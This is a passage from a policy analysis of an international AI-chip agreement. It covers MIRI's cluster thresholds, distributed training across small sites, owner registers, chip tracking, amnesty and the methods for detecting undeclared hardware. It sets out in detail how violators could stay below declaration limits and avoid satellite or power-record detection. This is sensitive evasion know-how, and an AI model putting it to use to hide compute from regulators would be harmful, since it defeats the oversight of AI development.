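*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company training a model across several of its own data centres and a community of volunteers pooling their computers over the internet. Companies have a strong reason to link their data centres, since few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites. Smaller experiments have already worked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic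 AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that was trained in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and matched single-data-centre quality. Large sites like those in Epoch AI's sketch pose little difficulty for a declaration rule, because each is far above the threshold by itself.

Sites below the threshold are harder to police. MIRI's first definition measured only computing capacity. A secret network of small sites would already have been illegal under the joint-work test, but an inspector who found one site would have seen a permitted number of chips on an ordinary internet connection, and the site's owner could have denied that it was connected to anything else.

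### The simulation study and the memory limit

In its April 2026 post, MIRI announced a simulation of such networks, changed its definition in response and described the full report as forthcoming. Rahman's report has since appeared, on 28 May 2026. It uses published experiments to estimate what a violator could train if every site stayed within 16 H100-equivalents, had a 100 Mbit/s connection and could run for about two years. The central calculation is

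C_quality = C × η × χ

where C is the total computation the chips perform. The factor η (eta) is the network's efficiency compared with a single data centre, and χ (chi) is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size for the amount of computation. C_quality is then the computation that a well-planned run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

Infrequent exchanges reduce η by about 2 to 10%, and compressing the data reduces it by about another 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the useful computation. The penalty χ matters because each site has limited memory. Small sites tend to hold small models, so a violator with a lot of computing power ends up training them for much longer than is efficient.

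| Computation after network losses | Rule with a threshold at this level | Cost of hardware | Data-centre run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

(The first run slightly overshoots its target.) MIRI calls these costs unappealing but not prohibitive. The last column is more encouraging for regulators than the headline figures, because a developer who spent $3.8 billion would get a model that a data centre could have produced with about a fifth of the computation. Secretly exceeding a legal limit appears considerably easier than matching the best models.

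Memory matters because, in the simplest form of distributed training, every site has to hold the whole model. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within MIRI's original limit and still train a fairly large model. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the combined memory of 16 H100s. By Rahman's estimate this cuts the largest model that a small site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. (Sites can share one larger model between them, but they then have to communicate more and lose efficiency.)

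The post says that the new limit nearly doubles a violator's costs and requires five times as many sites. In the full report, a model of equal quality still requires about five times as many sites, but the extra cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP is only about 50%. The other two costs in the table do not change, because Rahman's cheapest estimates for them already fit within the memory limit. The amendment therefore does not change the $1.6 million cost of breaking MIRI's own ban. It also makes a secret network easier to detect only if the network was already large. The post mentions tens of thousands of sites, but the largest case in the report has fewer than 5,000 and the smallest needs only a few.

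All these figures are extrapolations. Rahman took the main efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and networks with up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Some assumptions also favour the violator, who is assumed never to run out of fresh training data or have trouble with slow or broken machines.

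The two-year period assumes that an agreement would slow progress in methods, chips and budgets. At present rates, a violator would do better to wait than to start a training run longer than about four and a half months. Rahman finds that six months of training would be enough to exceed the limits. The estimates are least certain at 10^26 FLOP and above. Predicting a breach of MIRI's much lower limit requires little extrapolation, because training Covenant-72B had already taken about half that much computation.

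### Can decentralised training catch up?

Some open projects train AI models on computers pooled over the internet. Epoch AI found that their largest training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while those of the leading companies grew about fivefold a year. The projects' runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they can find enough hardware.

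Epoch AI compares today's decentralised training networks with two earlier networks. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment, and AI hardware of the same value could support a leading training run. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that today's decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It considers large training runs over the internet technically feasible but does not expect them to match those of the leading companies this decade.

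This is good news for a government that wants to watch only the most advanced developers. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so the gap to that figure matters more for its plan than the gap to the leaders. The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's survey used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, already well above the level at which MIRI would require approval. At 20-fold growth a year, they would pass the ban threshold within months. These were public projects, though, and a secret network would find it harder to recruit helpers and buy chips.

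### Boundary cases

The two limits give clear results for data-centre equipment but odd ones for some ordinary computers. The figures below for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, are calculated from Rahman's numbers for a 72-chip rack. The gaming card is Nvidia's RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory and a TPP of about 6,700, or 0.42 H100-equivalents. The desktop is a 2025 Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory.

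| Equipment in one building | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
| One eight-chip Blackwell server | 18 | about 1,500 GB | Yes, on both |
| One 72-chip Blackwell rack | 164 | 13,824 GB | Yes, on both |
| 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 | 1,024 GB | Yes, on speed |
| 40 gaming cards | 17 | 1,280 GB | Yes, on speed |
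| Three desktops with 512 GB each | less than 1 | 1,536 GB | Depends on the meaning of "accelerator memory" |

A laboratory that replaced its two H100 servers with a single Blackwell server would have half as many chips but would have to declare them for the first time. Rahman expects the memory limit to affect mainly clusters of 17 or more specialised chips, which is right for H100s but not for newer chips. The 72-chip rack is clearly covered, and Scher and colleagues use it as an example.

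Gaming cards are a harder case, because thirty-eight of them are enough to exceed the speed limit. An esports arena or a large internet café could therefore have a covered cluster without doing any AI work. But exempting all gaming equipment would leave a gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Gaming cards are less suited to training than data-centre chips, so a count based on speed alone overstates their usefulness. *Report on frontier model training*, an online analysis of training costs, attributes the high price of data-centre chips mainly to their memory and communication rather than their processing power.

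The wording of the new limit matters for the desktops. In its post, MIRI says the limit applies to "high-bandwidth memory", but the definition printed below uses the term "accelerator memory". High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of fast memory, stacked in layers beside the processor in most AI chips. Gaming cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. Desktops with unified memory have one pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share, which is not HBM either.

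If only HBM counts, the three desktops have none and fall far below both limits. If the law counts all the memory that an AI processor can use, they exceed the limit by 256 GB, despite having less computing power than one H100. Rahman seems to have the narrower meaning in mind, since he says that rendering farms with GDDR memory would stay well below the threshold. The treaty text has the broader term and does not define it. (A rendering farm with 38 of the gaming cards in the table would be covered anyway, because of their speed.)

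The narrower wording burdens ordinary owners less, but it covers only one memory technology, so a manufacturer that switched to another type would take its chips outside the limit. Legislators could instead count any memory above a stated speed. They would also have to decide whether an ordinary desktop processor is an "AI chip". The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but other hardware may also count if people can effectively repurpose it.

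### Owners, tenants and chips in storage

MIRI's definition of a covered cluster does not depend on who owns the chips. A company with 12 H100s in each of ten cities owns 120, but none of the chips belongs to a covered cluster if each office does its own work and the offices are linked by ordinary internet connections. A law could instead count all the chips that one owner holds, wherever they are. Officials could then prove a violation from purchase records, without showing that the machines worked together.

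Such a law would need to count subsidiaries with their parent company, or an owner could stay below the threshold by putting each site in a separate company. It would also need to define control. An investment fund might hold majority stakes in 30 start-ups with eight H100s each. Counting all 240 chips as the fund's holding would make sense if the start-ups trained models together. If they share only an investor, the authority would learn very little from the total.

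In a colocation centre, the co-location test would count together hardware that belongs to unrelated customers. If five customers each keep eight H100s in the same building, the test treats the chips as one cluster of 40, yet none of the customers can be expected to know what the others have installed. Only the operator could add up the total, so the duty to declare it would have to fall on the operator, who would need a right to ask customers what they have installed.

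Rented chips are easier to count, since they normally sit in a large data centre whose operator has to declare them. If tenants declared them too, the register would count the same hardware twice. Tenants are harder to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers so that none sees a reportable amount, and compares this to splitting bank transactions to avoid money-laundering checks. A know-your-customer rule would reveal the total only if records from different providers were combined.

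MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, counts stored chips because its co-location test does not require them to be plugged in. It treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until officials certify their destruction, which prevents an owner from describing a usable reserve as scrap. These rules would also cover a repair shop with a shelf of faulty cards and a retailer with 38 new ones in stock, though a separate part of the draft tracks new AI chips until someone installs them.

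The draft forbids states from breaking up covered clusters to escape the rules, or rotating smaller groups of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Private owners would need an equivalent rule, with a separate offence for breaking it. The owner of a small cluster that has to move would still own the chips and would access them remotely, much as cloud customers access hardware now.

### A wide rule or a narrow one

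A rule that counted together only chips in one building with fast links would be easy to understand, and few people would break it by accident. But it would let owners legally avoid declaring their chips by splitting them between buildings. MIRI's joint-work test is meant to prevent this. An ownership test would also help, because it would identify a split holding before anyone had to prove what the chips were doing.

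Each broader rule for counting machines together brings in people who pose no obvious danger, such as volunteers for a protein project or companies that share a colocation centre. It also makes compliance depend on facts that an owner may not know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an objection that goes further, from the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller. He argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers at best unrealistic. This is a serious objection to a rule covering every connected GPU, but it has much less force against a rule for large data centres, which have few owners and are hard to mistake for anything else.

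The law could limit the damage by using different counts for different duties. A company could report the total it controls, including its subsidiaries, since this requires little more than an inventory. The heavier duty to accept monitoring could apply to chips in one place under one operator, who can find out what is there. The joint-work test could apply only to people who knowingly combine smaller groups of chips for AI training, which would exclude the protein volunteers and the internet café. Two strangers with 16 H100s each could still work together in secret, and neither would have anything to declare before then.

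## What owners would file, and how existing hardware would be brought in

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, owners would report their covered clusters to an authority in their own country, and each state would combine the reports into a register for the Coalition Technical Body. Private companies already comply with one arms control treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, through domestic law. Scher and colleagues cite a 1998 US statute that, together with Commerce Department regulations, bound companies to the convention's terms.

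The treaty text sets the contents and deadlines of the state's register, but each country would have to write its own form for owners and set the deadlines for filing it.

### What goes on the form

For each covered cluster, the register must list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers (or other unique identifiers, where these exist), along with the interconnects that link them. A laboratory with three eight-chip H100 servers would enter its address, the 24 H100s and their serial numbers, and a description of the network that joins the servers.

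Officials can use the chip type to convert the holding into H100-equivalents and look up the chips' memory. Serial numbers let an inspector check that the chips in the racks are the ones declared, and they prevent an owner from showing the same chips at two sites. From the interconnects, officials can estimate how many of the chips could train one model together.

The list does not include the name of the owner, the operator or the tenant. A treaty can work without names because each state answers for everything on its territory, but a prosecutor needs them. The owner may also be hard to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre developer or outside investors may own chips jointly with a technology company, often through a separate company created for the purpose. A national law could avoid much of this trouble by requiring the site's operator, who can count the machines,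 to file the declaration and name the owners.

### From purchase to scrapping

Under Article VI of the draft, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory through sale and transfer until someone installed it in a declared cluster. The Coalition Technical Body would normally approve sales within and between member states. Any factory that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

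This system does not clearly account for small buyers. Under Article VI, the tracking of new chips is meant to end when they reach a declared cluster. But a laboratory may keep eight H100s without declaring them, so if it buys eight new ones, they never reach such a cluster. Elsewhere, the draft only requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every such chip because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters.

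States would update the register at least every 90 days. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so an owner who installed them just after an update could finish an illegal run about two months before the next update.

The rule on moving chips gives better protection. A state must give the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, within the country or to another, and the Body must approve it before the chips leave. Inspectors may watch the move. For international transfers, the two states and the Body also agree on the route, who has custody and how the chips will be received. In an emergency, the owner's state can report the move afterwards.

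Article V sets no minimum size for a transfer, so read literally it covers even a single faulty chip being returned to the manufacturer. A data centre with 100,000 chips that replaced 1% of them each year would return about three a day. The Body could give standing approval for routine returns, but smugglers might then disguise other shipments as returns.

A broken chip stays on the register until its owner destroys it by an approved method under official oversight and the state submits a destruction certificate. Selling or salvaging its parts requires separate permission.

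### Lighter duties

Executive Order 14110 required much less. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above its threshold had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes quarterly reports that would also have covered plans for the following six months. The MIRI register records only what a holder already has, although the transfer rule gives two weeks' notice of changes.

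The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", who would also have had to answer follow-up questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Developers of large models would have reported on their development work, ownership and cybersecurity, according to Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar objects to the rule's reliance on computing thresholds.

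According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, covered persons with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter in a nil return. This is useful because someone who regularly signs such a statement can hardly claim later to have forgotten the duty. The MIRI draft has no equivalent for owners just below its threshold.

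The Bureau planned to add the duty to its existing surveys of American industry, so companies would have had to supply information but not get permission for anything. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order it was based on two months later. Steptoe identifies a second legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry. The revocation did not repeal that Act, so a later administration might try to use it for a similar rule.

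The European Union has a reporting duty with a much lower threshold, but it was created for energy policy. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 350 H100s. Operators report each year on matters such as electricity, water and waste heat. The duty applies whatever the servers are used for, and the reports do not list individual AI chips.

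A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9183, would create a similar duty for AI data centres above 50 megawatts. Its 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The companion Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), would require operators to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency on energy, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.

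If an operator failed to comply, the agency would first seek corrective action. It could impose an administrative penalty only if no report had arrived six months after the due date, and would base the amount on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay. An operator that filed an inaccurate report on time would not face this penalty. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which may improve the proposal's chances, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

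U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a set of protections for the public. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have very high-powered racks or liquid cooling, and any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever its power. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site, including its water use, wages and the financial vehicles behind it.

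To get this information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on cooperation. These powers are much stronger than those in the environmental bill, which leaves the agency to check what operators submit. But S. 4214 sets no fine or prison term for an owner who withholds information.

| Duty | Threshold | Who reports | How often | Individual chips listed? |
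|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners to their state, states to the Coalition Technical Body | At least every 90 days | Yes, with serial numbers where available |
| Proposed Commerce rule | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 101,000 H100s | Companies and others with large clusters | Quarterly | No |
| EU directive | 500 kilowatts | Data centre operators | Annually | No |
| H.R. 9183 | More than 50 megawatts | Data centre operators | Annually | No |
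| S. 4214 | More than 20 megawatts with specialised equipment, or AI at scale | The Secretary of Energy | Quarterly | No |

The environmental reports could still give a rough idea of a site's computing capacity. The Senate text lists electricity use and performance per watt among the subjects for its reporting guidelines, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of total performance. The estimate might expose a large error in a hardware declaration, but not a few hundred missing chips.

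### What sellers and cloud providers would report

Scher and colleagues propose checking owners' declarations against sales records. Governments would collect several years of these records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials would then compare the buyers with the owners who had declared.

A chip maker's records may not show the final owner. Epoch AI points out that the immediate customer is sometimes a company that assembles servers and sells them on. Each reseller would therefore have to report its own sales, with serial numbers, or the records would show only the first buyer.

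American rules already make sellers watch for suspicious customers. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance to help companies prevent the diversion of chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* lists some of its warning signs, including a sudden jump in orders, a residential address and a data centre without adequate infrastructure. The law firm also warns sellers against "self-blinding", or avoiding facts they would rather not know, because violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties. A declaration regime would require sellers to report ordinary sales as well as suspicious ones.

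Cloud providers have information that neither sellers nor owners can supply. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A register of owners would therefore contain almost nothing about two of the world's leading AI developers.

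A know-your-customer rule could fill this gap by making providers record who rents the chips, how many they rent and for how long. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose a narrower rule, under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A provider checking compliance with MIRI's training limits would have to identify domestic customers too.

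Quarterly reports would arrive too late, so providers would have to check large customers before giving them access. A customer renting 1,000 H100s can pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would require approval, in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. Providers also rent from each other. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and supplies it to its own customers, so a rule that required providers to report only their direct customers would sometimes identify only another provider.

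### The chips already sold

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's capacity. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

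Accurate declarations from five companies would therefore have put about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents on the register. Small clusters would take much more work. Scher and colleagues model the distribution of cluster sizes and expect states to register most of the chips quickly but most of the clusters slowly. A government worried about the largest projects would achieve a great deal in the first few weeks. MIRI's plan also depends on registering the many small owners, because its threshold is so low.

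Public estimates of the total stock are too rough to show whether those small owners have declared. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end, and the totals do not subtract retired chips. An error of 1% in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough to equip 12,500 sites with 16 each. A government would need sales records for individual chips to notice that gap.

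Officials would also have to settle on one definition of an H100-equivalent before adding up the returns. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while MIRI uses 16-bit speed or TPP. The results are usually close, but a chip that is unusually fast in one format could be above the declaration threshold under one method and below it under the other.

### Deadlines and compulsory moves

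Article V gives states 120 days from the start of the agreement to locate, list and consolidate all their covered clusters. Consolidation means bringing the chips into declared facilities that inspectors can reach and monitor. An appendix to the same draft has a different timetable:

- On day 1, monitoring begins at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and officials go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.
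- By day 10, it extends to clusters above 1,000.
- By day 100, it extends to clusters above 100.
- By the end of the second year, it covers everything above 16.

A state that followed the appendix would miss Article V's deadline by about 20 months. Under the appendix, all owners would have to report at the beginning, and officials would spend much of the two years looking for those who had not, which partly explains the difference. But someone with 24 H100s would then have to file on the first day, possibly before hearing about the law.

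National laws could avoid this by setting one date for filing and a later one for moving the chips. Filing takes little more than an inventory, whereas the chips can be moved only once a facility has enough space and electricity for them. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation could take longer if states had to build more data centres. With separate dates, an owner who had filed on time and was waiting for space would not have committed an offence.

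Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, provided the authorities could secure them and install monitoring equipment. Under the appendix, clusters of fewer than 1,000 would be moved to a manageable number of secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying major shipments. The appendix gives no general rule for sites between those sizes, except that chips must move if the authorities cannot secure or monitor the building. The Coalition Technical Body could later order a state to consolidate further if there were still too many sites to monitor.

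A long grace period would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do it. The draft tries to limit this by starting with the largest clusters, which could do the most damage in the shortest time, and by forbidding owners to split or conceal clusters while they wait. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, so that their owners would have less chance to empty them after hearing about the new law.

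### Amnesty and buy-back

An owner who acquired chips illegally may be afraid to declare them, and the MIRI draft contains no amnesty. Many chips could be involved. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI cites a separate estimate of more than 100,000 H100s and A100s (the H100's predecessor) in 2024 alone.

A purely domestic amnesty would not protect owners of smuggled chips from prosecution abroad. If a Chinese company declared 500 smuggled H100s, the chips' serial numbers could lead investigators to the original buyer and perhaps to the smugglers. The draft also requires the Coalition Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the United States, whose export controls the smugglers broke. A promise by China not to prosecute the company would not bind American prosecutors.

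The two countries would therefore have to agree on how prosecutors could use a declaration. They might protect the current holder of the chips from prosecution for a few months and still let investigators pursue the smugglers. The United States might resist even that, because it would let companies keep the benefit of breaking its rules. Without some protection, though, holders would be least likely to declare smuggled chips, which are the ones governments know least about.

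Buy-back could attract law-abiding owners who do not want the trouble of compliance. In the storage and compensation programmes that Scher and colleagues describe, owners could sell their chips to the government or keep them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. The government could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them so that nobody could repair them for secret use. Scher and colleagues think these programmes would be most useful for clusters of around 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, and could account for a large part of each country's consolidation effort.

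At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, buying 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion. Buying 20 million would cost about $620 billion, so a government could realistically purchase only a small share of the world's stock. It would also have to choose the price carefully. If it paid too much, traders would buy up old chips to sell to the programme, and if it paid too little, owners might prefer the black market. One way to encourage early sales would be to start near the market price and reduce the offer every month. (Whether the state must compensate owners whom it forces to move is a constitutional question.)

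### The register as a target

A thief could use a complete register to find out which university building contained half a million dollars' worth of small, portable equipment. Companies could see how much computing power their competitors had, and hostile states could plan sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes. Some of this risk is inseparable from the plan's purpose, because one advantage of consolidating the chips, according to Scher and colleagues, is that members could disable them more easily if a state kept violating the agreement.

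The draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to protect commercial, security and state secrets, and requires inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. They also cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

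These safeguards are meant to keep outsiders away from the data, but the draft also requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China every declaration, register and inspection result in full. A laboratory in Germany with 24 H100s would have its address and network details in the files of two foreign governments, and would have good reason to worry about a leak from either one.

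Publication adds little danger for the largest data centres, since satellites can see them and the press has covered many of them. Publishing their electricity and water use, as the American bills would, therefore carries little risk. But it would be reckless to publish the addresses and serial numbers of small clusters, because almost nobody outside the organisation may know where they are.

National authorities could keep the addresses of small clusters to themselves and send the international body only totals. But the United States and China would then have to trust each other's totals, and MIRI designed the sharing rule so that they wouldn't have to. As a possible compromise, a state could give the Coalition Technical Body a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in its register, which would not reveal the entry but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors could then choose a few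 entries at random, ask the state to disclose them, and visit those sites. They could confirm that the listed chips were there and that nobody had changed the entries since filing, but they would learn nothing about chips that were never listed.

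## How undeclared hardware would be found

An owner who never files leaves nothing on the register for an inspector to check, so the authority has to look for the chips themselves, or for traces of someone buying, powering or talking about them. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares this search with the other tasks in enforcing a chip agreement, tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail first as thresholds come down, because the other tasks deal with chips that officials already know about.

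The search would be hardest at the start. If monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, the number of hidden chips could only fall afterwards. In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues list methods for finding existing chips and rate how useful each would be at different cluster sizes. They give separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for foreign inspectors checking on that government. The ratings are judgements and do not come from trials.

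| Method | Government searching at home | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful down to 1,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful down to 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 | The same |
| Electricity use | Somewhat useful down to 10,000 | Very useful down to 10,000 |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful down to 100, somewhat useful at 16 | Somewhat useful down to 16 |
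| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful down to 16 | Very useful down to 16 |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 100 and 16, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000 down to 16 |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and 16 | Not used |
| Inspections | Very useful down to 100, somewhat useful at 16 | The same |

No method in the table works for a single H100. For 16 H100s, a government could rely mainly on mandatory reports, offers to buy chips, and police work against illegal traders. Methods that detect a building from outside work only for much larger numbers of chips.

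### What is visible from outside

Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, or a little over 20 with their servers and cooling. A small business could use that much power without attracting attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The table scales that figure down and lists what someone outside the building might notice, based mostly on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of cooling equipment.

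| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Large transmission lines, a substation and a very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
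| 16 | 21 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive |

Satellite images can reveal large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts as the rough lower limit for satellite detection, but acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

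Infrared cameras can pick up the waste heat from chips, which is unavoidable because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. But factories and cold stores give off heat too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but they photograph only the outside of a building, and a hostile state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

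Electricity companies' records offer a separate check. AI data centres usually draw power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are closed. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to visit one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to such sites, including every aluminium smelter, to make sure nobody had converted them into secret data centres.

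In electricity records, a 100-kilowatt cluster looks like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even a large site can stay out of those records if it generates its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could probably power a big secret site off the grid, though the site would still have to get rid of its heat. Buried transmission lines could not be photographed, but Scher and colleagues note that the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites.

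As chips become more efficient, more computing power fits under the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection, just as it would under a legal threshold set in megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a site that draws 10 megawatts would hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years, up from 10,000. Satellites would then miss increasingly large clusters while algorithmic progress made small ones more dangerous.

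The operator of a declared data centre could attribute a secret hall's power use and cooling towers to the declared hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares the designs of nuclear plants with what their operators have built, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests the same check for data centres. For underground sites, inspectors could place sensors nearby to pick up vibration from fans and compressors. These sensors can help confirm a suspicion, but officials must already know where to put them.

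Internet traffic is of little help in finding a single site, because the heavy traffic between its chips stays inside the building. A network of small sites has to send some of that traffic over the public internet, although its operators can disguise it.

### Accounting for every chip

Sales records lead officials to the buyer and do not depend on what the building looks like. The basic calculation resembles a stocktake:

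missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed − chips lawfully held below the threshold

Any error in the terms on the right carries over into the answer. The last term is especially hard to estimate because owners below the threshold do not have to report anything.

The public figures are still far too rough to reveal undeclared hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to small known companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only about 15% of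 the chips.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows how much a bookkeeping mistake can distort the remainder. In April 2026 the organisation found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

Officials could use serial numbers to match individual chips in sales records and declarations instead of comparing totals. They would lose track of chips if a reseller kept poor records or lied, or if someone diverted the chips before installation, a weak point that the UN Scientific Advisory Board also identifies. Records from firms that make racks, cooling units and other specialised parts may also lead officials to a data centre whose chips came through unofficial channels.

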